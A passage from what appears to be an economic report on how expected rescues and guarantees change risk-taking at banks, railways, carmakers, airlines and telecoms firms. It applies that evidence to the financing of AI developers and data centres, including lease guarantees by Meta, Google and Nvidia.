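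Much of the extra risk came from a boom in crop prices, which almost doubled between 1914 and 1919. Insured banks expanded most in counties whose crops rose furthest in price. Depending on the measure, these differences between counties explain one-third to two-thirds of the effect of insurance. Excluding the war years shrinks the estimated fall in cash from 3.5% of assets to 0.4%. Protection may therefore look harmless until a boom makes risk-taking attractive. After crop prices collapsed in 1920, all the insurance schemes failed, and depositors lost money in every state but Texas. The states had never guaranteed the insurance funds, so depositors had less protection than they thought.

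The main weakness of this comparison is that states did not adopt insurance at random. The states that adopted it tended to have many small banks that depended on one or two crops, and they might have had a wilder boom anyway. Calomiris and Jaremski found similar effects when they looked only at counties on either side of a state border, which makes this explanation less likely. Aldunate (2025), in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Risk-Taking, and Failures*, also compares state and national banks across states. In a 2015 draft, he found that insured banks gained deposits but did not take more risk or fail more often. Calomiris and Jaremski respond that the draft compared only three pairs of states, one year before insurance and one year after, and could not clearly separate the effect of insurance from the effect of the wartime boom.

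Bolivia's case more closely resembles a change from an implicit guarantee to an explicit one. The central bank repaid all private deposits when two banks failed in 1994, but in later failures it favoured small depositors and sometimes paid late. In December 2001 the country introduced formal deposit insurance, which covered, on average, 60% of a bank's private deposits. Banks paid a flat premium regardless of their risk.

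Ioannidou and Penas (2008), in *Deposit Insurance and Bank Risk-Taking*, examined 31,374 business loans made between 1999 and 2003. Loan officers rated every borrower from 1 (best) to 5 when they made the loan, so the ratings show what the banks knew at the time. After insurance began, the chance that a new loan had a rating worse than 1 rose by 6 to 7 percentage points, compared with an average of about 12%. Banks charged more interest on these loans but did not demand more collateral.

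Every Bolivian bank gained insurance at once, so there was no uninsured group for comparison. Ioannidou and Penas adjust for economic growth, interest rates and local competition, but something else may have changed at the same time. Differences between banks make their explanation more convincing. Before insurance, banks that relied more on large depositors made fewer risky loans, and riskier banks had to pay more interest on savings. Both patterns disappeared afterwards, as one would expect if large depositors had stopped paying attention.

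Deposit insurance does not always increase risk-taking. Ioannidou and Penas cite Karels and McClatchey, who found that American credit unions took less risk after they adopted deposit insurance in the 1970s, and Gropp and Vesala, who found the same for explicit deposit insurance in Europe. Gropp and Vesala argue that a formal promise to depositors made it more believable that other lenders would not be rescued. The effect also varies between banks. *Deposit insurance adoption and bank risk taking* (2013) finds that banks moved 15% closer to default, on a standard measure, after countries adopted insurance, but that large and already heavily indebted banks did not react, possibly because their lenders had already expected a rescue.

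### When banks expect a rescue

Deposit insurance protects a bank's customers, but German banking associations also run funds that can put capital into a member bank to save it. No bank can be sure that it will get this help. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, used records of every such rescue between 1995 and 2006 to test whether banks that were more likely to get help took more risk.

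Dam and Koetter estimated each bank's chance of a rescue from conditions in its region, including politics, and then tested whether banks with a better chance got into trouble more often. Comparing rescued banks with the rest would prove little, because a bank in distress may have been reckless or merely unlucky. When the expected chance of rescue rises from one standard deviation below the average to one above it, the yearly probability of distress rises from 6.6% to 9.4%. This is a substantial increase, but most of the risk is present even when a rescue is less likely.

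The method assumes that regional politics affects banks' risk only through the prospect of rescue. If politicians who favoured rescues also pressed banks to lend to struggling local firms, the method would wrongly count the extra risk as an effect of expected rescues. An earlier version of the paper, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011), also tested whether supervisors could reduce that effect. Measures aimed directly at managers, such as dismissing them, reduced it. Financial penalties reduced it less, and warnings did not reduce it.

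In the United States, the Treasury invested about $205 billion in banks in 2008–09 through the main part of its Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) identifies 416 listed banks that applied, of which the government approved 329, and compares the approved banks with similar banks that it turned down. Approved banks did not lend noticeably more, but they lent to riskier borrowers. Their acceptance rate for mortgages that were large relative to the borrower's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with that of the rejected banks. They also moved money from Treasury bonds into riskier securities.

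The approved banks looked safer because their ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6% relative to the rejected banks, but their estimated default risk rose by 21.4%. Most of the new risk came from choosing riskier loans and securities within the same regulatory category, so the capital rules did not account for it.

Some approved banks never took the money, yet their risk rose by a similar amount, which suggests that the extra capital was not the main cause. Duchin and Sosyura think banks took approval as a sign that the government considered them worth saving and would probably help them again. This evidence comes closer than any other on banks to separating the effect of an expected rescue from the effect of public money.

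However, the government turned down weak banks, and rejection may have frightened some of them into caution. That would widen the gap between approved and rejected banks even if approved banks had changed little. Duchin and Sosyura compare banks in similar financial condition and use banks' local political connections to help predict who was approved, but neither method can remove the effect of rejection. Their main tests leave out the 17 largest banks, though including them gives similar results. Esade's *Risky business* describes a study by Del Viva and colleagues of how far bank shares resembled lottery tickets over a longer period, from 1980 to 2014. They also concluded that bailouts encouraged rescued banks to take more risk.

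Allen Berger, Raluca Roman and John Sedunov reached a more favourable conclusion about the same American programme in *Did TARP Reduce or Increase Systemic Risk?* (2020). They measured how much each bank would contribute to a system-wide financial crisis and found that aid reduced recipients' contributions, especially those of larger and safer banks, mainly because the new capital left them less dependent on debt. This finding and Duchin and Sosyura's could both be right, since a bank can choose riskier loans and still pose less danger to other banks if it has more capital to absorb losses. But the two studies differ on whether the extra capital outweighed the extra risk.

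Berger and other co-authors also studied Germany and found that banks took less risk after receiving compulsory capital support, except during crises. The rise in risk that Dam and Koetter found came from banks that expected such help, whether or not they received it. The two results are compatible because a rescued bank gets stricter supervision along with the money, while a bank that only hopes for a rescue has neither. Duchin and Sosyura add that German regulators imposed support on the weakest 7% of banks and then watched them closely. In the United States, by contrast, approval for support was a sign of official confidence.

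### When the state withdraws its guarantee

If protection encourages risk, removing it should make banks more careful. Until 2001, public guarantees covered the debts of Germany's savings banks, which belong to local governments and lend mostly to households and small firms. In July 2001, after private banks complained that the guarantees were unfair, the European Union required Germany to end them. No financial crisis prompted the decision, so its effects are easier to isolate than those of a rescue.

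*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) followed the business borrowers of 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006. After the decision to withdraw the banks' public guarantees, borrowers' average financial health score, based on their accounts, improved by 7.7%. The average loan shrank by 17.5%, and borrowers paid about 0.9 percentage points more interest even though they were safer. The savings banks had dropped some of their riskiest customers and become stricter with new ones. The change was largest at banks that had previously made the riskiest loans.

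Banks that had never had the guarantee showed no such change, so a general shift in German lending is an unlikely explanation. But Gropp and colleagues could not link those banks to individual borrowers, so they used cruder measures of risk for that comparison. Germany also had a recession in 2002–03, which may have affected small local lenders differently from other banks.

Savings banks became more careful before they lost the right to issue guaranteed debt in July 2005. Debt issued by then stayed guaranteed if it fell due by the end of 2015. The banks were responding to an expected loss of protection, whereas the American depositors of 1909 had not responded in advance to insurance they might gain. A bank making a five-year loan has to consider its later funding, but a depositor can wait and move money once the insurance starts.

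The same decision seems to have had the opposite effect on the Landesbanken, large, partly public regional banks that dealt mainly with companies and other banks. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2011) compares them with private banks that had no guarantee. In the 2014 version, the Landesbanken, especially those that stood to lose the most future profit, lent to riskier borrowers after 2001. They also increased their exposure to asset-backed commercial paper (short-term debt secured on pools of loans), a global market that collapsed in 2007.

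Landesbanken relied heavily on selling bonds, so losing the guarantee threatened their whole business. Savings banks had local depositors and did not compete with one another, so they still had profits worth protecting. The long notice period may also have done harm, because the Landesbanken could raise guaranteed money for four more years while their prospects worsened. Neither explanation is certain, but the contrast shows that withdrawing protection can increase risk if it also removes the future profits a firm would lose by failing.

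### Firms with little left to lose

In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley argued that American deposit insurance had seemed harmless for decades because rules limiting competition made a bank's licence valuable. A bank that failed would lose its licence and the future profits from it, so its owners had good reason to be cautious. As competition increased, licences lost value and insured banks became more willing to gamble.

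Keeley measured the value of a bank's licence by comparing the bank's market value with the book value of its assets. Among large American banks between 1970 and 1986, those with more valuable licences held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors considered them safer. Some of this may reflect good management, which makes a bank both more valuable and safer.

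The savings and loan crisis shows what can happen when owners have almost nothing left to lose. Suppose a savings and loan association owes 100 to insured depositors. It can hold safe assets or take a gamble with a 30% chance of adding 30 to its assets and a 70% chance of subtracting 30. The gamble loses 12 on average.

| Value of assets today | Owners get if safe | Owners expect from gamble | Insurer loses if safe | Insurer expects to lose from gamble |
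|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 120 | 20 | 15.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 105 | 5 | 10.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
| 95 | 0 | 7.5 | 5 | 24.5 |

Owners with a stake of 20 refuse this bad bet, but they accept it once their stake falls below about 13. If the association is already insolvent, they have nothing to lose by gambling. Closing it then would cost the insurer 5, while letting it gamble would cost 24.5 on average.

Many real associations got into this position around 1980. They had made 30-year mortgages at low fixed rates, and when interest rates rose sharply they had to pay depositors more than they earned. Regulators lacked the money to close them all, so they relaxed capital and accounting rules and let insolvent associations stay open. Congress raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account in 1980 and let the associations move into riskier lending. Because the government insured their deposits,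 even insolvent associations could attract new money by offering high interest rates, and many put it into speculative property.

Some of the gambles paid off, and falling interest rates saved other savings and loan associations, but 1,043 failed between 1986 and 1995. The failures cost about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. Fraud, a fall in oil prices and changes in property taxation contributed to the failures, as did expected protection. Deposit insurance mattered mainly because it kept money flowing to associations that cautious lenders would have abandoned.

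A similar pattern may have preceded the bank failures of March 2023. In *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks*, Erica Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that the banks most reliant on uninsured deposits sold or reduced their hedges against rising interest rates in 2022. This let them report profits but left them exposed if rates kept rising. Jiang and colleagues compare this to a gamble by owners with little left to lose, though some managers may simply have expected rates to fall. It is harder to test whether the later protection of all Silicon Valley Bank's depositors made other banks bolder, because every bank in the country learned of it on the same day, leaving no unaffected banks for comparison.

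### Rivals without protection

Protection can also change how unprotected firms behave. A protected bank borrows cheaply, so it can offer savers higher interest or charge borrowers less. Its rivals must match these terms and earn smaller profits. By Keeley's reasoning, they then have less to lose and may take more risk.

Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2010), in *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, tested this using 2003 data on more than 5,000 banks in 30 rich countries. They used a rating agency's opinions to estimate each bank's chance of rescue, from 0 to 1. To measure the protected competition a bank faced, they multiplied each rival's chance of rescue by its share of the country's bank assets and added up the results. If one rival had 30% of the assets and a 0.9 chance of rescue, another had 20% and a 0.5 chance, and the rest had no chance of rescue, the total would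 be 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37.

Banks whose competitors were more protected took significantly more risk, whether measured by problem loans, capital or liquid assets. There was no evidence that protection made the protected banks take more risk, unless the state owned them. Perhaps cheap funding gave private banks profits they didn't want to lose, which offset the temptation to take more risk.

This study compares different banks in a single year, so it is weaker evidence than the German or Bolivian studies, which follow banks through a change in protection. Countries whose governments protect many banks may differ from others in ways the study does not capture. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel also admit that their method of turning ratings into probabilities was somewhat arbitrary, and they assume that private banks without a rating would never be rescued. But they checked the result with other estimates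 of the chance of rescue and with a model that traces the effect through competition.

### How far the evidence applies to AI firms

AI developers cannot raise money from insured depositors, who have no reason to ask how it is used. Their lenders are more like Bolivia's large depositors before 2001, who had seen the state rescue some banks but had no firm promise of rescue. Those depositors still demanded higher interest from risky banks, which suggests that lenders keep much of their caution when they have only a vague hope of rescue. They may be less cautious with a borrower that looks too big to fail. Ioannidou and Penas found that, before deposit insurance, Bolivia's largest bank took more risk than its size alone would predict, though a single bank is weak evidence.

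AI developers also get much of their funding from shareholders. A developer with little debt is like the savings and loan association with assets of 120, because its owners would bear most of the loss if a gamble failed. A rescue that protected only lenders would be worth little to those owners. A company that has borrowed 80% of the cost of a data centre is more fragile. If the data centre cost 100 and its value fell by 8, the owners' stake would drop from 20 to 12, below the point at which the association's owners began to gamble. But the company could not keep raising money as insolvent associations did unless its lenders were confident of a rescue.

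The leading AI developers could be more cautious for the reason Keeley gives, since investors value them largely for profits they have yet to earn. But they have to compete for those profits without the legal protection from competition that banks had. A developer that thinks it will lose those profits by falling behind may see caution as more dangerous than taking risks.

The boom in crop prices is a closer parallel to AI. Insured American banks took the most extra risk where rising crop prices made borrowing to expand look safe, and a boom in demand for AI computing could have the same effect on data-centre companies. A calm period is therefore poor evidence that an expected rescue does little harm. Bank supervisors can also inspect a bank's loans and remove its managers, which weakened the effect of expected rescues in Germany, but nobody supervises an AI developer's borrowing in this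 way.

These studies all measure financial risk, such as lending to weak borrowers, thin capital and volatile share prices, and none measures how carefully a company tests a product that could injure other people. They are therefore much better evidence about an investment collapse than about a disaster caused by an AI system.

The effect on unprotected rivals could carry over to AI even if lenders to AI developers remain fairly careful, because it depends on competition rather than deposits. If lenders thought the state would save one developer but not the others, that developer could borrow more cheaply and charge less for its models. Its rivals would have to accept lower profits or find another way to keep up, perhaps by borrowing more or testing less, so the extra risk might appear at companies that nobody expects the state to save.

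## What happened in industries other than banking

Railways, car makers, airlines and telecoms companies resemble AI companies more closely than banks do. But most of the evidence on them comes from individual histories with no comparison group, which makes it weaker than the best bank studies. A large loss of public money does not by itself prove that protection made a firm reckless.

### Why a funder who has already lost money keeps paying

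Around 1980 the Hungarian economist János Kornai argued that firms in socialist economies paid little attention to profit because they knew the state would cover their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) applies the idea to market economies too. A firm's budget constraint is soft when it expects someone outside to give it more money because it has made a loss. A fixed subsidy does not soften the constraint, because the firm still bears the cost of whatever it wastes.

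Most explanations were political, such as a government's fear of unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a lender interested only in profit can end up doing the same. In its model, a good project takes one period and a poor one takes two, at a cost of 1 per period, and the lender cannot tell them apart at the start. Suppose a finished poor project would bring the lender 1.2 after supervision costs.

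1. The lender puts in 1 without knowing that the project is poor.
2. It then discovers the truth, but cannot get the first 1 back whatever it does.
3. If it stops, it loses 1. If it lends another 1 and collects 1.2, it loses 0.8 in total.
4. It therefore lends again, although it would never have started the project had it known.
5. The entrepreneur knew all along that the project was poor. She gains from a finished project and loses from an abandoned one, so she applied only because she foresaw the second loan.

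The lender makes a second loan whenever the finished project would bring in more than that loan costs. A threat to stop lending would have deterred the entrepreneur if she had believed it, but she has no reason to. Unlike the earlier rescue game, this one involves no damage to outsiders. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that the problem is worse if the lender is a state that cares about everyone's gains and not only its own profit.

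Dividing the lending between two lenders can make the threat believable. Suppose the finished project is worth 3 if it succeeds, and that close supervision costs the first lender 0.6 and raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%. A sole lender gains 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from supervising, so it supervises. But if the first lender has run out of money, a second lender must supply the next 1. Even if the second lender expected close supervision, it would need 1.67 of the 3 to break even. The first lender would then gain only 0.4 × 1.33 = 0.53 from supervising, less than the 0.6 it costs, so it wouldn't supervise. The second lender can't see the supervision but can work this out. With a 20% chance of success, it would need 5 from a project worth at most 3, so it refuses to lend, and entrepreneurs with poor projects stop applying.

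However, divided lenders also turn away good projects that pay off slowly. This matters for AI because a developer may need many years of funding before it makes a profit. But the model also implies that a developer with one very large backer can have a soft budget even if no government is involved.

### Public losses and private conduct

The cost of a rescue to taxpayers does not show whether the firm expected help when it took the risk, or whether that expectation changed its conduct.

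| Case | Whom the help protected | Could the firm have foreseen it? | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific railways, 1862–69 | Builders and private bondholders | Yes, the law set the terms in advance | Almost all repaid with interest, decades later |
| Chrysler, 1979 | The company and its shareholders | Possibly, after Lockheed in 1971 | None; the state made a profit |
| Airlines, 2001 | The airlines | No | About $5 billion in grants |
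| General Motors and Chrysler, 2009 | Factories, workers and suppliers, but not the old shareholders | Possibly, after Chrysler in 1979 | More than $10 billion |
| Solyndra, 2009 | The company, through a federal loan | Yes, in a contract | About $500 million |
| Airlines, 2020 | Airlines, their staff and their shareholders | Possibly, after 2001 | About $54 billion in payroll support, mostly grants |

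The railways cost the public little, but they provide the clearest evidence of changed behaviour. For each mile of track a company finished, the government lent it bonds worth $16,000 on flat land, $48,000 in the mountains and $32,000 on the high ground between the mountains. The company sold the bonds for cash and had to repay the government after 30 years. An 1864 law also let it borrow the same amount from private lenders, who would be repaid before the government.

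The companies built in ways that increased their payments under the formula. The Central Pacific persuaded officials to rule that the Sierra Nevada began about seven miles from Sacramento, on nearly flat land, and collected the mountain rate from there. The Union Pacific added a nine-mile bend to its route west of Omaha. In Utah, the two companies' crews passed each other and kept preparing parallel lines until Congress approved a meeting point in April 1869. The Union Pacific's leading shareholders also owned its main contractor, Crédit Mobilier, which overcharged the railway, so they could profit from construction even if running the trains never made money.

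These distortions match the payment formula so closely that they are hard to explain any other way. But the government was paying for miles of track, not covering losses, so the case is better evidence about badly designed subsidies than about rescues. Reckless railway building also happened without government bonds. The Northern Pacific received land but no bonds, and its overexpansion helped bring down its banker, Jay Cooke, in the panic of 1873.

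Solyndra, a Californian maker of solar panels, cost the public far more relative to its size, but the evidence that protection made it reckless is weaker. In September 2009 the US Department of Energy guaranteed a $535 million loan for a new factory. A federal bank made the loan, so no private lender had to judge the risk. Solyndra's panels were designed to avoid silicon, which was expensive, but the price of silicon then collapsed. When the company ran short of cash, the department agreed in early 2011 that investors who put in another $75 million could be repaid before the government if the company failed. This resembles the second loan in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, except that the state gave up its priority for repayment instead of lending more. Solyndra went bankrupt in September 2011.

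Solyndra's private investors lost about $1 billion, so they had good reason to be careful. The federal loan guarantee probably let the company build a larger factory than it could otherwise have financed, but that was the purpose of the programme. The Department of Energy's inspector general later found that Solyndra had given officials misleading information, which is a failure of screening rather than moral hazard. The department also lent Tesla $465 million in 2010, and Tesla repaid it nine years early. We can infer little from the difference between these outcomes about whether public support made either company take more risk.

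### Car makers and airlines after a precedent

Chrysler became more cautious at first after its federal rescue, although American car makers should have grown careless if one rescue teaches an industry to expect another. The company had been building cars without orders from dealers and lost about $1.1 billion in 1979. Congress agreed to guarantee its loans on the condition that workers, banks and suppliers made sacrifices, and Chrysler closed plants and turned to smaller cars. It became more cautious under pressure from its creditors and a federal board, and merely expecting a rescue would not have put it under that pressure.

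The three big Detroit companies all knew about the precedent but later behaved differently. In 2006 Ford mortgaged most of its assets to borrow about $23.5 billion, which helped it survive 2009 without the emergency loans that General Motors and Chrysler took. Those two companies had no comparable cushion. Expecting a rescue might explain that, but so might Ford's good timing or its rivals' heavier obligations. The precedent cannot explain why only Ford prepared, because all three companies knew about it.

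Once General Motors and Chrysler were in trouble, the government behaved as the theory of soft budgets predicts. George W. Bush's administration promised them $17.4 billion in December 2008. In March 2009 Barack Obama's administration judged that neither company had a workable plan, and then put in tens of billions more to take them through bankruptcy. It did so mainly to protect jobs and suppliers, not to recover the first loans.

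The terms were hard on investors. The old shareholders lost almost everything, and General Motors' chief executive lost his job. Chrysler's senior lenders received $2 billion for claims of $6.9 billion, a loss of 71%, while a health fund for retired workers, which ranked below them, got a majority of the new company's shares. As at Credit Suisse, a lender could have predicted the rescue correctly and still lost most of its money. The same could happen to investors who count on a large AI company being rescued because of its importance.

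Airlines could not have planned their finances around the attacks of September 2001, so moral hazard is an unlikely explanation for their losses that autumn. The board that issued loan guarantees afterwards refused some applicants, including United Airlines, which went bankrupt within days of being turned down in December 2002. Delta and Northwest went bankrupt in 2005. Shareholders therefore had little reason to conclude that the state would always protect them.

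By 2020 the largest airlines had spent most of a decade's free cash flow on buying back their own shares, which left them with less money when the pandemic cut air travel. They may have been counting on a bailout, as critics said, or they may simply have been optimistic. In 2017 American Airlines' chief executive, Doug Parker, told investors he did not think the company would ever lose money again. Many companies with no history of rescues were also buying back shares in those years. The terms of the 2020 aid restricted buybacks and dividends for a time, so airlines' behaviour immediately afterwards reflects those conditions more than the effect of being rescued.

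### The telecoms boom without a general rescue

Telecoms companies built far too much capacity in the late 1990s, even though they could not count on a general rescue. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 had opened local telephone service to competition, and growth in internet traffic seemed to justify almost any amount of capacity. According to Morgan Stanley data on the House Financial Services Committee's website, telecoms and broadband companies raised over $1 trillion in shares and debt from 1998, excluding bank loans.

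Gabriel (2002), in *Telecommunications Sector, Bruised and Battered, Looks to a Brighter Future*, written for the US deposit insurer, reports that only 2–5% of US fibre-optic cable was carrying traffic. This figure exaggerates the waste, because burying cable accounts for about 5% of the cost of a working line, so it makes sense to lay spare cable while the trench is open. The collapse in new investment is better evidence of excess, with orders for communications equipment falling from about $13.3 billion in June 2000 to $3.6 billion in September 2001.

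Lenders to telecoms companies lost heavily. According to Moody's figures cited by Gabriel, telecoms companies accounted for 13.3% of the value of corporate bond defaults in 2000 and 25.8% in 2001. Altman and Bana (2003), in *Defaults and Returns on High Yield Bonds*, count only risky American and Canadian bonds and find a share of about half in both 2001 and 2002. A record $96.9 billion of those bonds defaulted in 2002. Communications companies accounted for 52% of that sum, and their bondholders recovered roughly 16 cents on the dollar, which implies a loss of about $42 billion that year.

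Estimates of the total debt vary. According to Converge Digest's *WSJ* (2003), Standard & Poor's counted $306 billion of telecoms and cable debt outstanding at the end of 2002, and $112.6 billion of defaults by 74 telecoms companies since 1999. Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, mentioned estimates of nearly $1 trillion in a speech to investors in October 2002, but these probably used a wider definition. Powell (2002) also put the fall in the industry's market value at $2 trillion and its job losses at nearly 500,000.

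WorldCom, the largest company to fail, presented itself as critical infrastructure that should not be allowed to collapse, according to Route Fifty's *WorldCom says it will stick by its government users* (2002). Its UUNet network carried a large share of American internet traffic, and the federal government bought $426 million of services from it in the 2001 fiscal year. In *Press Briefing on WorldCom Situation*, Powell (2002) said his priority was to keep those services running, even through a bankruptcy. He urged other agencies not to make the company's troubles worse but offered it no money.

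WorldCom went bankrupt days later, in the largest filing in American corporate history at the time. Standard & Poor's expected the failure to raise borrowing costs for the rest of the industry, according to Light Reading's *S&P* (2002), but the government did not pay WorldCom's lenders. Altman and Bana report that the lenders recovered only 12 to 14 cents on the dollar. The network kept running, and the company later left bankruptcy as MCI.

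Powell complicated this counterexample in his October speech, when he said that earlier policy had "explicitly and implicitly signaled" that the government would protect new entrants from failure. However, he was talking about companies that entered local telephone markets with help from regulators, and he stressed that the government had never offered them the capital they needed. He also had a reason to blame his predecessors, because he wanted to change their rules. Some investors may have hoped that the Federal Reserve would cut interest rates if shares crashed, as it had in 1998. But the option prices that Kelly and colleagues studied showed no sign that investors in technology shares expected the state to limit their losses.

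Other explanations account for more of the boom. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) attributes it to changes in technology and regulation, which led to highly uncertain market forecasts that proved highly inaccurate. Lenders also relaxed their standards. According to Investment Executive (2003), Moody's blamed the wave of defaults partly on an unprecedented volume of very risky bonds issued in the late 1990s, and partly on slow growth and accounting scandals. WorldCom, for example, had falsified its accounts to hide its true financial position.

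An investment boom can therefore become excessive even when nobody expects a rescue. Investors can lose enormous sums of their own money because they misjudge demand, trust false accounts or fear missing out. Overbuilding by AI companies would not, on its own, be evidence that anybody expected a bailout. But the telecoms bust does not show that such expectations are harmless. If investors had expected a rescue, they might have funded WorldCom for longer, making the eventual loss larger.

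### A promise to buy corporate bonds

In March 2020 the pandemic almost closed the American bond market to new borrowers. On 23 March the Federal Reserve promised for the first time to buy the bonds of companies outside finance, provided they had investment-grade ratings, meaning that rating agencies considered default unlikely. It began buying bond funds on 12 May and individual bonds on 16 June. Researchers can therefore use the weeks between the promise and the first purchases to see what the promise achieved before the Federal Reserve bought anything.

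*It's What You Say and What You Buy* (Boyarchenko, Kovner and Shachar, 2020) measured spreads, the extra interest companies pay compared with the government. Average spreads on existing bonds fell by almost one percentage point in the three days after the announcement. The Federal Reserve announced other measures on the same day, but spreads fell by nearly 0.7 percentage points more on eligible bonds than on other bonds, which suggests that the promise itself mattered. Between the announcement and the first direct purchases, eligible companies became four times as likely to issue new bonds. By the end of June, investment-grade issuance was more than triple its level at the same point in 2019.

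Boyarchenko and colleagues found that companies which needed to refinance at first still paid more on new bonds than before the pandemic, and that eligible companies' borrowing costs returned to normal only after the programme was fully running. The purchases themselves had small effects. They estimate that each direct purchase lowered the spread on the bond concerned by 0.06 points. *The Fed Takes on Corporate Credit Risk*, a Boston Fed paper, estimates a reduction of 0.03 points that lasted six to eight hours. It also finds that, after the announcements, spreads fell as much on bonds over the programme's maturity limit as on those within it, so the promise to buy bonds seems to have reassured investors about the whole investment-grade market.

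Haddad, Moreira and Muir (2025), in *Whatever It Takes?*, used option prices to explain how a promise could have such a large effect. Investors expected that, if conditions got worse, the Federal Reserve would support prices five times as strongly as in the middle scenario. In a 2023 draft, Haddad and colleagues estimated that if prices would otherwise have fallen by 30%, the expected support would have raised them by 35%, leaving them 5.5% down. If prices would have risen by 10% anyway, the support would have added 1%.

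Suppose a bond trades at 100 because investors see a 25% chance that it will fall to 70 and a 75% chance that it will rise to 110. If the Federal Reserve's promise to buy corporate bonds changes those two prices to 94.5 and 111.1, the bond's price rises immediately to about 107. If the good outcome follows, the Federal Reserve has to do very little. Haddad and colleagues estimate that corporate bonds gained $500 billion to $1 trillion in value on the announcement, although the purchases eventually came to less than $15 billion.

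Industrial companies could benefit from this support without a direct rescue. In March, Boeing sought at least $60 billion of government help for aircraft makers. On 30 April it instead raised $25 billion from private bond investors and said that it no longer needed government aid. Boeing received no public money directly from the sale, but the investors bought its bonds in a market that the Federal Reserve had promised to support.

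None of the studies cited here shows that companies later chose riskier projects. Haddad and colleagues find that after the programme ended, corporate bond prices responded less than before to signs of danger in the share market, which suggests that investors still expected help in a crash. They mention moral hazard only as something this could cause. Money and Banking's *Fed's Big Stick Lets It Speak Powerfully* (2020) called the backstop a source of "potentially serious moral hazard", but that was a warning, written four months after the announcement. Much of the money companies raised in spring 2020 went into cash and other liquid assets rather than new investment, which looks more like caution than risk-taking.

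A similar promise in an AI crash would most help large technology companies with investment-grade ratings. A loss-making developer without such a rating would not qualify under the March 2020 terms, but it would benefit indirectly if a qualifying company were paying for its data centres.

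## How losses on AI data centres and chips are divided

An unprofitable AI developer can occupy a data centre that nobody would have built relying only on the developer's promise to pay rent, because richer companies supply the money or guarantee the rent. Bond funds, insurers and pension plans lend against those promises. If demand for AI computing is lower than expected, each company or lender's losses depend on what it bought or which contracts it signed.

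### Who pays for the build-out

Until recently, large technology firms paid for most AI data centres with their own cash. When such a firm builds too much, its shareholders bear the loss and its lenders are barely affected. *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that debt is now replacing cash, and that AI investment is approaching $600 billion this year. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI-related financing makes up nearly a quarter of new investment-grade bonds in the United States.

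Bonds that finance identical data centres can carry very different risks. The holder of an ordinary Microsoft bond has a claim on the whole company, so income from office software can repay the bond even if a data centre stands empty. A lender to a separate project company can be repaid only from that project's rent and resale value, plus any guarantee.

| Source of money | What repays it | Who loses first |
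|---|---|---|
| A technology firm's own cash | The firm's later profits | The firm's shareholders |
| Ordinary corporate bonds | Income of the whole firm | The firm's shareholders |
| Private credit to one project | Rent and resale value of the project | The project's owners |
| Asset-backed bonds | Income from particular data centres | The owners, then holders of junior bonds |
| Shares in an AI developer | Whatever the developer has left after its debts | The shareholders themselves |

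Insurers and pension funds supply much of the private credit. They owe annuities and pensions decades from now, and long leases promise income over a similar period. Asset-backed bonds are still a small part of the total. Almazora (2026), in *SEC exemption clears path for more data-center asset-backed bonds*, reports that sales of asset-backed bonds tied to data centres rose from $2.4 billion in 2020 to $15.5 billion in 2025, and expects a record in 2026.

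Until November 2026, the owners of the leading independent developers were mostly venture funds, technology companies and employees. On 19 November, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each. The Associated Press called the sale, worth about $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. That price valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, so the buyers took on only about 5% of the risk of owning it. Fortune reported that the shares fell below $83 within a week and stood about 45% above that price by 4 December.

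Many savers already had an indirect stake in Anthropic through Amazon and Google, which both own part of it. The sale exposed the public more directly, and further sales by early investors would shift more of the risk to the public. The sale gives lenders extra protection only to the extent that the money went to the company for new shares, rather than to early investors for existing ones, because the company can use that cash to absorb losses before its lenders suffer any.

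### Three promises that lenders rely on

Private guarantees in AI deals cover the value of a building after its tenant leaves, another company's rent, or unsold computing capacity. Meta, Google and Nvidia have each disclosed such a guarantee.

Meta's guarantee concerns Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana with an expected cost of $27 billion. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture to build it with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl, which took 80%. The companies described an arrangement that works like this:

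1. The joint venture owns the campus, and bond investors supply most of the money.
2. Meta leases the whole campus for four years at first, with options to extend.
3. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation, the parties establish what the campus is then worth.
4. If it is worth less than an agreed sum, Meta makes a payment towards the difference, subject to certain conditions.

If the agreed sum were $20 billion and the campus would fetch only $12 billion, Meta might owe $8 billion. Lenders can therefore treat a four-year lease almost like a much longer one. Meta is free to leave, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet. But leaving would cost it most when data centres are cheap, which is probably when it would most want to leave. Bond investors valued the promise less than Meta's own debt. They received about 6.6% interest, roughly a percentage point more than on Meta's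 long-term bonds.

In August 2025 Fluidstack, a young company that rents out AI computing, signed ten-year agreements to rent space at a site in New York State. The site's owner, the bitcoin miner TeraWulf, had to borrow to convert it, and lenders had little reason to trust that Fluidstack would keep paying for a decade. Google guaranteed $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's obligations and within days raised the guarantee to $3.2 billion. In return it received warrants that could give it about 14% of TeraWulf. If Fluidstack stopped paying, Google would have to cover its obligations up to that limit, and the warrants would probably lose value too.

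Nvidia agreed in 2025 to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys its chips, does not sell to other customers. CoreWeave disclosed that September that the obligation lasts until April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. The agreement reduces the risk to CoreWeave's lenders from idle machines, but Nvidia could end up renting back its own chips when the market already has too many.

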